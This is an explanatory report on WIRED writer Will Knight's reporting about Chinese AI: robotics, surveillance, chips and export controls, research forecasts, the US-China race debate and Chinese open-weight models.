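# Will Knight's reporting on Chinese AI and the AI race

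## Who Will Knight is and how he covers AI

Will Knight is a senior writer who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for the American technology magazine WIRED. He began writing about AI when it was out of favor, spent more than a decade at MIT Technology Review, and first went to China in 2015 to report on robots. In his articles and interviews, he has taken positions, some firm and some tentative, on questions that governments and AI companies now argue over: how strong China is in AI, whether the United States should treat the technology as a race, how close machines are to human intelligence, and whether anyone will regulate them. This report draws on interviews with Knight, his MIT Technology Review articles, and other people's accounts of his WIRED articles, but not on the WIRED articles themselves.

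### From New Scientist to WIRED

Knight joined New Scientist, the British science weekly, after college and worked on its technology team. AI was then "in the doldrums", he recalled in *Tales from the Hype Beat*, a Carnegie Council podcast interview with the researcher Arthur Holland Michel on October 26, 2023. People in the field call such periods of low interest and funding AI winters. Knight remembered buying a university textbook on AI with only a small chapter on neural networks, the programs that learn patterns from examples and now underlie most of the field. He did see modest progress in programs that were learning, by statistical methods, to sort spam from real email, which people had until then tried to do by hand.

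He became New Scientist's online managing editor and also worked at the technology site CNET, according to Talking Biz News. In 2008 he moved to MIT Technology Review. He was its news and analysis editor when he appeared on the radio program Science Friday to discuss why Google had bought eight robotics companies in half a year. He later became senior editor for AI, and his staff profile, MIT Technology Review's *Will Knight*, lists his subjects as machine learning, automated driving and robotics. His headlines from the summer of 2019 covered deepfakes of presidential candidates, a self-driving bicycle with a Chinese AI chip, and Toyota's household robots, which he expected to "still suck for a while". China was by then a regular subject. His biography at Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, Stanford HAI's *Will Knight*, highlights his work on fundamental advances and on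 China's AI boom.

WIRED hired him to cover AI, probably in late 2019, since the last story on his MIT Technology Review profile is dated October 21 of that year. In 2023 he told Holland Michel that he had been writing about AI for over a decade, which understated his experience, since he had left New Scientist fifteen years earlier.

### What he looks for

Knight described AI to Holland Michel as somewhat like software, a technology that changes every industry it touches. To choose stories from such a wide beat, he looks for the most important consequences he can think of. He said these tend to involve the power of particular companies, relations between states, and the rights of individuals. He also reports on fundamental advances, because he thinks it is important to understand how the technology works. In 2023 he found balancing the two kinds of reporting one of the hardest parts of the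 job.

Later in the same interview, Knight complained that companies were announcing what might be the most powerful technology in history while refusing to let outsiders examine it, which he said did not feel like science. The complaint connects the two halves of his beat, because when only a company knows how its system works, a reporter who asks about the mechanism is also asking about the company's power. That interest suits his employer, WIRED. The Columbia Journalism Review's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026) describes the magazine's staff as seeing their job as holding the most powerful companies and individuals to account, which has made WIRED unpopular with much of the technology industry.

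Knight also writes newsletters for WIRED. The first was Fast Forward, an AI newsletter that his colleague Tom Simonite launched and edited, according to Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*. *Will Knight*, an entry in VC Sheet's directory of press contacts, lists Knight as its writer and describes its theme as how AI and other emerging technologies will change people's lives. In July 2025, WIRED announced five subscriber-only weekly newsletters, each by one of its journalists, according to Roush (2025) in *Wired is launching five newsletters, audio versions of articles*. Knight writes the one on AI, called AI Lab.

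*Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Arielle Goldstein, a WIRED manager, told an industry audience that the newsletters should feel conversational and give readers the author's personality. So Knight's opinions in AI Lab are closer to a column than to a news report. His colleagues Louise Matsakis and Zeyi Yang write a separate WIRED newsletter on China, Made in China; Hickey (2025) interviewed Matsakis in *Numlock Sunday* when Made in China launched. Knight is a technology reporter who covers China through its AI, and the country is only part of his beat.

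### From Deep Blue to ChatGPT

Over his long time covering AI, Knight has developed a theory about how people react to new AI. When a machine does one impressive thing, observers conclude that it is becoming generally intelligent, like a person. He says he has seen this happen repeatedly.

His earliest example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Knight interviewed Kasparov and talked to the machine's builders, and he describes its method as old-fashioned. Custom chips looked as many moves ahead as they could, guided by some clever rules of thumb. Nothing in that method would help a computer read a newspaper or cross a room. Yet Knight recalled that much of the reporting at the time treated AI as a giant brain about to take over everything. The idea predated this coverage. The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had proposed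 a successful chess machine as a milestone. Times Higher Education's *King toppled by knights in the quest for computing holy grail* recounts the expectation that such a machine would show how computers could do other intellectual work.

Knight says the same thing happened when IBM's Watson played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and again with Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaZero. Each time, engineers had built a machine with a particular ability, and the public thought it had a mind. He attributes this to a human tendency to see intelligence in other things. When a machine does something clever, people imagine what else it must be able to do and overlook its limitations.

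His latest and most complicated case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. It runs on a language model, a program that learns from a huge quantity of text to predict the next word, and it writes by adding one likely word or piece of a word at a time. A model with only this training will continue any text, but the continuation may not be helpful. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Knight pointed out that these people reward answers that seem good or convincing, and that a company could use the same process to make a model promote a product or an opinion persuasively.

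He thinks ChatGPT affects people more strongly than a chess machine could because it converses. When people talk with someone, they assume there is an intelligence behind the words, though they can't prove it and ordinarily don't need to. They make the same assumption about a program that can hold a conversation.

ChatGPT fits the pattern less well than its predecessors do. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas one language model can translate, summarize, write computer code and argue about philosophy. Knight conceded much of this. He called the models "general-seeming", recalled that the difficulty of language had helped bring on earlier AI winters, and said that people in the field had been startled when more data and computing power produced abilities they had not thought this approach could reach. People have often overestimated narrow systems since Deep Blue, which is a good reason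 to distrust first impressions of a machine, but that history does not establish what a particular machine can do or rule out the arrival of a general one. Knight did not claim otherwise in 2023. He said he did not know, and offered his doubts about human-level AI as a hunch, with separate arguments about what language models lack.

### Some terms

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, also called weights, which are the many numbers that determine what it predicts. A company can keep the trained weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. If anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights, the model is called open-weight. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not its weights are published.

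Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run a model, and scaling means improving a model by training it with more data and compute. If scaling works, a country short of advanced chips will find it harder to improve its models. That is the reasoning behind US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials can try to stop chips at a border, but no government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied its weights.

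Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the writer Max Read, uses a stricter definition: a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. The choice of definition can decide an argument, because a machine that equaled people at nine out of ten kinds of work would count as AGI only under the first.

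### Robots, cars and a first trip to China

Knight was wary of demonstrations before ChatGPT, partly because of his experience in a self-driving car. For MIT Technology Review's *Driverless Cars Are Further Away Than You Think* (2013), he sat in the driver's seat of a BMW prototype as it drove itself along a Bavarian autobahn at about 120 kilometers per hour. Laser scanners, radar and cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. Software gave each lane a value based on the car's speed and the behavior of nearby vehicles, and used these values to choose whether to overtake, hold its place or move out of the way. Knight was astonished to find himself relaxing. Then a small car swung in front of him, the BMW kept closing on it, and he braked with less than a second to spare. When asked whether the prototype would have stopped in time, the BMW engineer beside him said it would have been close.

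Knight concluded that full automation could take decades, partly for practical reasons. The spinning laser sensor on the roof of Google's test cars cost around $80,000, and two international treaties required a driver to be in full control at all times. The harder problems were the handover from machine to human and software that could not yet handle oncoming traffic, roundabouts and pedestrians. Werner Huber, BMW's head of autonomous driving, told him that a distracted driver might need five to seven seconds to take over again, so the car would have to predict that far ahead when it would reach its limits.

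Knight's article advised readers to watch the German carmakers rather than Google, which had never built a car. That advice did not hold up. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Knight's broader caution held up better, since the service came seven years after the article and covered only part of one metropolitan area. It also depended on laser sensors and detailed maps, which the MIT roboticist John Leonard had warned Knight might never suit cars for sale. A taxi fleet can spread the cost of such equipment over many more rides than a private buyer can.

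At WIRED he extended this interest to the military, and in 2023 he published a feature on autonomous systems for which he looked closely at the US Navy. Its Fifth Fleet was testing cheap uncrewed craft in the Gulf of Oman to see more of what was happening at sea and respond faster. He told the Carnegie Council that systems that learn from data do not always behave predictably, a point that recalls the BMW. Anyone who uses them in a critical setting has to engineer around that, he said, and this kind of engineering is still new.

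Knight first traveled to China in 2015 to write about the country's growing skill in robotics. He left determined to learn some Chinese before he returned, he told Chineasy, a site that teaches the language, in its profile *Will Knight*. His feature from Shanghai and Beijing, MIT Technology Review's *China Is Building a Robot Army of Model Workers* (2016), opens with a robot that has stopped working. It was supposed to put stickers on boxes at an electronics factory owned by Cambridge Industries Group, whose chief executive, Gerald Wong, wanted machines to replace two-thirds of his 3,000 workers within the year. Wong showed Knight a task that still couldn't be automated, attaching a flexible wire to a circuit board, because the wire never curled the same way twice.

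Knight reported both China's lag in factory automation and its push to catch up. China had 36 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, against 164 in the United States, 292 in Germany, 315 in Japan and 478 in South Korea. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, had promised a million robots by 2014 but installed only a few tens of thousands. The American roboticist Rodney Brooks told him that at trade shows in the region he and his colleagues made a game of spotting which Western machine each small company had copied. But wages in Shanghai had more than doubled in seven years, giving factory owners a strong reason to automate, and the province of Guangdong had promised $150 billion to equip its factories with robots.

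Knight judged it very likely that manufacturers across China would automate successfully and that the country would become a leader in advanced automation, though he worried about what would happen to the workers. He based this partly on the views of Kai Yu, who had run an AI laboratory at Baidu, China's dominant Internet search company, before founding the startup Horizon Robotics. Yu argued that the learning techniques Chinese Internet firms had developed for search and shopping would carry over to intelligent machines. Starting in 2017, Knight's reporting on China shifted to AI itself.

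## China as a serious AI power: his reporting from 2017 to 2019 and how it held up

Knight made his case for taking Chinese AI seriously in "China's AI Awakening", an October 2017 article that later opened MIT Technology Review's *China Tech*, a Japanese collection of the magazine's articles. He wrote that the West may have invented AI, but its future was taking shape in China. While many Western countries worried that AI would destroy jobs and widen inequality, China's leaders were betting that it would revive a slowing economy. Knight urged the West to copy their drive rather than fear it.

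Knight began with a poker match on the island of Hainan, where a program called Lengpudashi, or "cold poker master", beat investors, entrepreneurs and a champion player. Poker is hard for a computer because each player sees only part of the game and has to bluff. Millions of people watched online, which showed China's enthusiasm for AI, although the program came from Pittsburgh.

The Chinese government had just announced a plan for its AI to match the West's within three years, for Chinese researchers to make major breakthroughs by 2025, and for the country's AI to be the envy of the world by 2030. Knight saw good reasons to think the plan would succeed. China had promised a high-speed rail network in the early 2000s and now had the most advanced one in the world. It also had many talented engineers and huge amounts of data. Baidu had built a system that recognized speech as well as a person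 a year before Microsoft did, though few Western critics or reporters noticed. Andrew Ng, who had run Baidu's AI work, told Knight that government backing sends everyone in China a strong signal and that the country would carry out the plan.

China missed the plan's first deadline, at least for the most capable systems. ChatGPT, released in 2022, came from San Francisco. The Wire China relayed a story, which its own source called apocryphal, that a senior Chinese official phoned the investor Kai-Fu Lee to ask why the Americans had built it when Lee had promised that China would be the AI superpower. China then closed most of the gap, partly through open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. By March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The United States still produced more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, according to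 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Knight was right to treat China as a serious competitor years before ChatGPT, though the official timetable he reported was too fast.

### Face recognition and surveillance

Knight saw China's loose limits on data as one of its advantages. Companies could collect and use personal data with few obstacles, so they had built databases that no other country had. These databases had improved their face recognition, which offices used to recognize workers, shops to recognize customers, and apps to verify users' identities.

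His main example was SenseTime, which researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong had founded in 2014. It sold image processing to China Mobile and the online retailer JD.com, and in July 2017 it raised $410 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Knight described the company's customers, ambitions and inventions, including a way to analyze the movements of a whole body with one camera.

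His colleague Mara Hvistendahl wrote about the politics in the opening article of MIT Technology Review's *A new era of China I* (2019). She reported that SenseTime had started a joint venture with Leon Technology, which managed surveillance infrastructure in Xinjiang, where the government was holding as many as one in ten adult Uyghurs in camps. She also cited Human Rights Watch's finding that the speech recognition company iFlytek was helping the government build a national voice database that could identify speakers on phone calls. In 2019 the US government put eight Chinese AI companies, including iFlytek, on a trade blacklist over allegations that their technology helped monitor Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, according to The China Project's *Chinese AI company iFlyTek thrives despite techno-trade war*. The lack of limits on data helped these companies improve their products, but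 it also made it easier for the state to use those products against its citizens.

### A fresh start in chips

MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry* (2018) opens with a tour of iFlytek's showroom, where a fake Donald Trump praises the company in Mandarin. The article has no byline on the magazine's site. Knight probably wrote it, since AI was his beat and he had interviewed one of its main sources, Kai Yu, about robots. However, it is safer to credit its claims to the magazine.

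The article describes decades of failure. Chinese researchers built a transistor soon after the Americans did, but the Cultural Revolution wrecked the young industry, and the equipment that factories imported in the 1980s went out of date before they could master it. In 2018 no Chinese chipmaker was among the world's fifteen largest. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that the best were at least five years behind. Chip performance usually doubles about every two years, so a five-year lag means a nearly sixfold difference.

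AI offered a way around this history. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, works best on chips that process data differently from ordinary processors, and companies everywhere had only begun to design such chips. China already had AI expertise and plenty of data. Baidu and Alibaba had announced AI chip projects, Yu's Horizon Robotics was developing chips for cars and robots, and Huawei had unveiled a phone chip with a neural-network section designed by the startup Cambricon. The magazine concluded that China's progress toward advanced chipmaking was "all but unstoppable", because no superpower can risk leaving such an important technology to others.

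Yu shared some of this optimism, saying there was "a chance China could win the AI chip race", according to Fox Business' *Google and Intel Beware*. But in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, VerWey (2019) compared China's plans with the earlier rise of Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and predicted that a shortage of skilled people and intense foreign competition would keep China from its goals.

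The optimistic argument understates the difference between designing chips and making them. As the magazine acknowledged, Huawei's new phone chip was made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. All of China's leading AI chip designers depended on TSMC, according to New America's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core*. AI had given China a fresh start in chip design, but the country still lacked factories that could make the most advanced designs.

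Huawei's later history supports this. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview from autumn 2025, former White House and State Department technology official Chris McGuire said that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, he said, it produced no AI chips until 2024, and the chip it made then was substantially worse.

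The five-year lag has hardly changed. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) still put China about five years behind in the mass production of leading-edge processors. Laboratory teardowns of chips from SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, suggested it was only three years behind TSMC, but American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* warned that such estimates can mislead. McGuire compared AI chips directly and found that Huawei, by its own published plans, will not match Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, until late 2027.

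A constant lag in years can mean a growing gap in performance, because Nvidia's chips now improve much faster than processors did in 2018. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025, and that its 2027 chip would be 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei plans for that year. Huawei's chip production capacity was also only 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will probably fall to 2.2% in 2027, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

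China's targets for 2030 also look distant. The government wanted China to produce $305 billion of chips a year and meet 80% of its own demand, up from $65 billion and 33% in 2016. When the magazine reported this, $305 billion was about three-quarters of the world's output. China could come closer in older, simpler chips, where it is expanding quickly. For AI chips, McGuire expects domestic production to fall short of domestic demand, which is growing rapidly.

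### Whether export controls slow China down

In late August 2022 the US Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling its most important AI chip, the A100, to Chinese customers, putting up to $400 million of the company's sales at risk that quarter (The Wire China, 2023). Wider rules followed within months. Yang (2023), now Knight's colleague at WIRED, described them as the broadest restrictions ever on the kinds of chips companies could sell to China.

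The main objection to such rules had already appeared in the 2018 chip article. Yungang Bao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the magazine that people in China now realized how easily the United States could stop their progress, and that this would "probably speed things up". A year after the 2022 rules, Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer process, which few had expected SMIC to manage. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* took this as evidence that Washington had set its limits too loosely. Chinese companies were still importing billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment and had bought hundreds of thousands of slightly weaker Nvidia chips. On that reading, China's progress under loose controls was little evidence of what tight ones would do.

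There is better evidence that the controls have increased China's effort. Replacing foreign chipmaking equipment is now Beijing's top industrial priority, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure*. iFlytek, which began looking for alternatives after the 2019 blacklisting, told Newsweek that it now trains a rival to ChatGPT without Nvidia's chips, though it said this on a press tour organized by China's Foreign Ministry. In 2025 China barred its large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. Ng argued in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* that Beijing would not have done so unless it had grown confident in its own industry.

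McGuire estimated, however, that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia's production in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips that year, each equivalent to 26 of Huawei's. Even if a generous share of Huawei's chips worked, making them would take 11 million silicon wafers, while TSMC produces 17 million a year in total. The most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. China cannot buy them, and McGuire considers them among the most complicated machines ever made.

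Fortune (2025) published a counterargument that chips are only part of an AI system. China has cheaper energy and engineering and is very good at packaging and linking chips. Huawei's largest clusters are more powerful than any single Nvidia system, although each chip is weaker. McGuire replied to a similar argument that his estimates already assume Huawei can link its chips without loss. Clusters don't solve the problem if Huawei can build only a few of them.

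Both camps have a stake in the debate. McGuire worked on these questions in government, and Nvidia wants to sell to China, so it benefits when people think Chinese chips are nearly as good as its own. Phenomenal World (2025) described Washington's partial reversal of the controls, which former officials from Trump's first term called a strategic misstep.

So far, the controls have probably slowed China's production of AI chips more than the added effort has sped it up. That could change over a decade or two, since export controls have seldom stopped a technology from eventually spreading. The magazine's forecast that China would get there "however fast it happens" had no date, so it fits either outcome. That makes it hard to refute and not very useful to a government deciding what to do this year.

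### The Allen Institute's forecast

In March 2019 MIT Technology Review covered a study from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The institute's researchers wanted to measure the quality of Chinese research as well as its quantity, and their study included a forecast with dates. This article is also unsigned on the magazine's site.

Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* analyzed over two million AI papers published through 2018. It ranked each year's papers by number of citations, then counted how many of the most-cited papers came from each country. A paper counted for a country if any of its authors worked there, so a joint paper could count for more than one country.

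China had passed the United States in total AI papers in 2006. Among the most-cited 10% of papers, the American share had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's had climbed to 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni fitted straight lines to the previous five years and extended them until they crossed. The lines for the top 10% crossed in early 2020, which required the 2.5-point gap to shrink by a little over one point a year. They used the same method to project that China would lead in the most-cited half of papers in 2019 and in the top 1% in 2025.

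Kai-Fu Lee doubted the timing, telling the magazine, "There's definitely momentum, but the time horizon is farther out." He said that the United States still had the vast majority of the most influential AI scientists and asked whether deep learning would exist without pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. His caution was fairly credible because he invests in Chinese AI and had been telling students how great its potential was.

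Later data mostly support the forecast:

- **Most-cited 50%, forecast for 2019:** Very probably correct. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found China level with the United States in the top 5% of AI papers that year. China does better in broader groups, so it very likely led in the top half.
- **Top 10%, forecast for 2020:** Correct, or at most about two years early. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, used a different database and found China ahead, with 2022 as the latest year.
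- **Top 1%, forecast for 2025:** Too early to score, because papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations. China's count among the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* puts the American count for 2024 at 41 as well, but this is a secondhand summary. The top 100 is also a much smaller group than the top 1%, which would have been about 1,430 papers in 2018.

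Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. CSET found that only 35% of the citations to China's most-cited papers came from outside China, and that American papers still led in international citations. China's top papers were mostly in computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while the American ones were mostly in new methods such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Lee was too cautious about the number of good papers, but he was right that a few exceptional ideas could matter more.

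Oren Etzioni, who led the institute's work with Field Cady, wanted the study to be a wake-up call. He asked Washington for more research money and for visas for AI students and experts. Since 2017, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89%, according to Stanford HAI.

### Ding's argument about adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks comparisons of top papers and breakthroughs miss the more important contest. He had already written in MIT Technology Review in 2019 that Westerners had a "hyped-up view" of China's AI abilities, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019).

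In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding distinguishes a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy, which he calls diffusion. He argues that diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and need further inventions in each of them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after factories reorganized around it. In his account, the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 because it spread machine tools through nearly every branch of industry, not because it dominated the most important new inventions.

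By this standard, China looked weak. Cloud computing is the usual way to deliver AI to a business, and in 2018 more than 85% of American firms used it, over double the Chinese rate. Fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their work, according to a 2020 report that Ding cites. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. Its censorship rules suited language models badly because users can ask a model about anything.

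Ding's argument is the strongest challenge to "China's AI Awakening", but it does not contradict everything in it. Knight reported that Lee's new institute in Beijing aimed to help thousands of Chinese companies use AI, not to invent the next AlphaGo. Lee thought the companies' backwardness made them ideal candidates for an overhaul, whereas Ding sees it as an obstacle. Knight also saw high-speed rail as a reason to believe in the AI plan, but Ding treats it as one of a few successes that are not typical of how China adopts technology.

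Much of Ding's evidence predates ChatGPT. China leads the world in industrial robot installations, according to Stanford HAI, but this is weak evidence against Ding's view, because a country with so many factories can install the most robots and still have fewer per worker than other countries. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong nearly reverses Ding's diagnosis in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, describing China as quick to adopt practical AI but still relatively weak at basic research.

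Productivity would be a better test than robots or cloud subscriptions. Ding reports that annual growth in China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labor and capital, fell from 2.8% in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. Those figures end in 2018, too early to show whether the AI drive Knight admired has raised productivity.

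## Whether the United States and China should treat AI as a race

Knight gave his clearest opinion on the race with China in his October 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, while discussing the US Navy. He said he found it "alarming" how hawkish Washington had become about China, and that everyone seemed obsessed with a potential conflict. He had been reading military history, and it struck him that a race to adopt a technology can become "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

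He didn't explain the mechanism, but it is familiar in the study of war. Suppose the US Navy deploys autonomous boats because it expects China to do so. Chinese planners see the boats and order their own, and American planners take this as proof that they were right. Both countries are then in a race that neither may have wanted.

### The Navy's tests

Knight had started reporting on military AI a couple of years earlier because he found most of the coverage knee-jerk. Much of it concerned Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage until Google employees protested. He chose the Navy because few reporters were looking at it and its work was moving quickly. The Fifth Fleet's testing in the Gulf of Oman was based on the idea that many cheap craft spread over a wide area can watch more water than a few expensive ships.

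Some of the people he met expected AI to transform war, but plenty of others did not. He said some people in the Pentagon had a strong incentive to appear to be racing to adopt AI, because it might create doubts among America's rivals, above all China. That tactic could backfire in the way he feared, by persuading Chinese commanders to hurry. Two months before the interview, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She openly presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

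Knight also doubted that AI was useful enough in war to justify the hurry. He said it was "not a slam dunk" that it worked at all, and that often it did not. Cheap drones changed the early fighting in Ukraine, but he attributed that more to their falling cost than to AI, and the effect changed after a while. He understood why governments felt pressure to keep up, because military power has always depended on technology. He expected the United States to become good at making unpredictable systems fairly reliable. He was more worried that countries with less money might deploy such systems before doing the engineering.

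That last danger does not depend on who is ahead, so it is harder to dismiss than the prophecy. Knight told the Carnegie Council that he was not an expert on military history, and he gave no example of Chinese planners reacting to the American tests.

### The case for racing

The strongest advocates of a race think that the first country to build AGI could permanently dominate the others. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes their arguments but opposes them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it gets powerful AI first. He favors an alliance of countries that would advance quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Under his plan, authoritarian governments could then adopt liberal democracy and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. Leopold Aschenbrenner,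 a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake.

This reasoning holds only if AGI is near, arrives suddenly and gives its first owner a lasting advantage. All three ideas became popular in the Biden administration. If they are right, a lead of a few months could matter more than anything else in foreign policy. If AGI arrives gradually, the country in second place has time to copy it, and a short lead is worth much less.

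The Trump administration still called AI a race but defined winning differently. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. This is a competition for customers with no fixed end, which is closer to Ding's idea of diffusion. It is a reason to sell American chips abroad, whereas the race to AGI is a reason to withhold them.

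Many of the people who promoted the race stood to gain from it, as Transformer documents. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition to argue against restrictions in Senate testimony in 2018. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, bought a full-page newspaper ad in 2025 to tell Trump that America had to win "the AI War". When California considered a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed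 if its backers mention China.

A self-interested argument can still be correct, and some of these people plainly believe theirs. Their self-interest weakens their case less than the evidence about China's aims does. AI+, the government's most comprehensive AI plan, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's compute in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

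This evidence is mostly about the government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a company can compete at the frontier without a national project. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI later, so its present indifference does not refute him. The evidence still weakens the claim that the United States must hurry because China's government is already racing to the same goal.

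Transformer dates American fears of losing to China to the 2017 state plan, which Knight reported on admiringly in "China's AI Awakening". He wanted the West to match China's ambition, so he never opposed competition itself. In 2023 he objected to hawkishness and to weapons.

### Open-weight models, from Llama to Kimi

One of Knight's WIRED headlines, "The US Needs an Open Source AI Intervention to Beat China", sounds like the attitude that alarmed him in 2023. However, editors often write headlines, so "beat China" may not be his phrase. Calling for open-source AI is also compatible with his earlier alarm, because a country that publishes a model's weights gives them to its rivals too, which is a much less threatening way to compete than deploying armed drones.

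The United States led in open-weight models at first, because Meta published its Llama models while OpenAI and Google kept their best ones private. The early Llama models were well behind the private ones. SemiAnalysis averaged scores on a set of tests, with the best result of each period set to 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models did not close that gap until Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 in July 2024. That December, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

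DeepSeek followed it in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced the approach only months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. It later found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not, so the private figure is probably the better measure of the gap in ability.

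Users moved to Chinese models over the following year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. China's share of new derivatives, models that people make by adapting an existing one, rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

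On July 16, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In blind comparisons, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader comparison of text. As recently as April, the US government's testing center had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

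The independent estimates are less dramatic than that headline. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, wrote in his Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* that he thought the model had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better still. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of that month's best models from OpenAI and Google (Willison, 2026).

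Some Americans think China owes much of its progress in AI to them. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and Axios reported that smugglers have supplied Chinese companies with restricted chips. Lambert accepts that Chinese companies have got around the chip rules, but he thinks distillation contributed little to Kimi K3 and credits Moonshot's skill and efficiency instead. He also points out that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. That would help explain how Chinese laboratories can stay close with far less money, but it would not show that they could lead.

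### Whether 2026 belonged to Qwen

Another of Knight's headlines, "So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen", is effectively a forecast about Qwen, Alibaba's family of mostly open-weight models. The AI Report's *WIRED Predicts Qwen Will Dominate AI Landscape in 2026* quotes WIRED's blunter version, "2026 will be all about Qwen."

The forecast was fairly accurate about adoption. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million downloads, about twice Llama's total. In February alone, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, more than double the combined figure for the next eight major developers. Qwen was also the base for 69% of new derivative models that month.

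Downloads exaggerate Qwen's importance, though. Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems fetch small models repeatedly, and Qwen's lead comes mainly from its small models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model use in January 2026. Those figures cover only the ten most popular models each month, so they probably undercount a family with as many models as Qwen.

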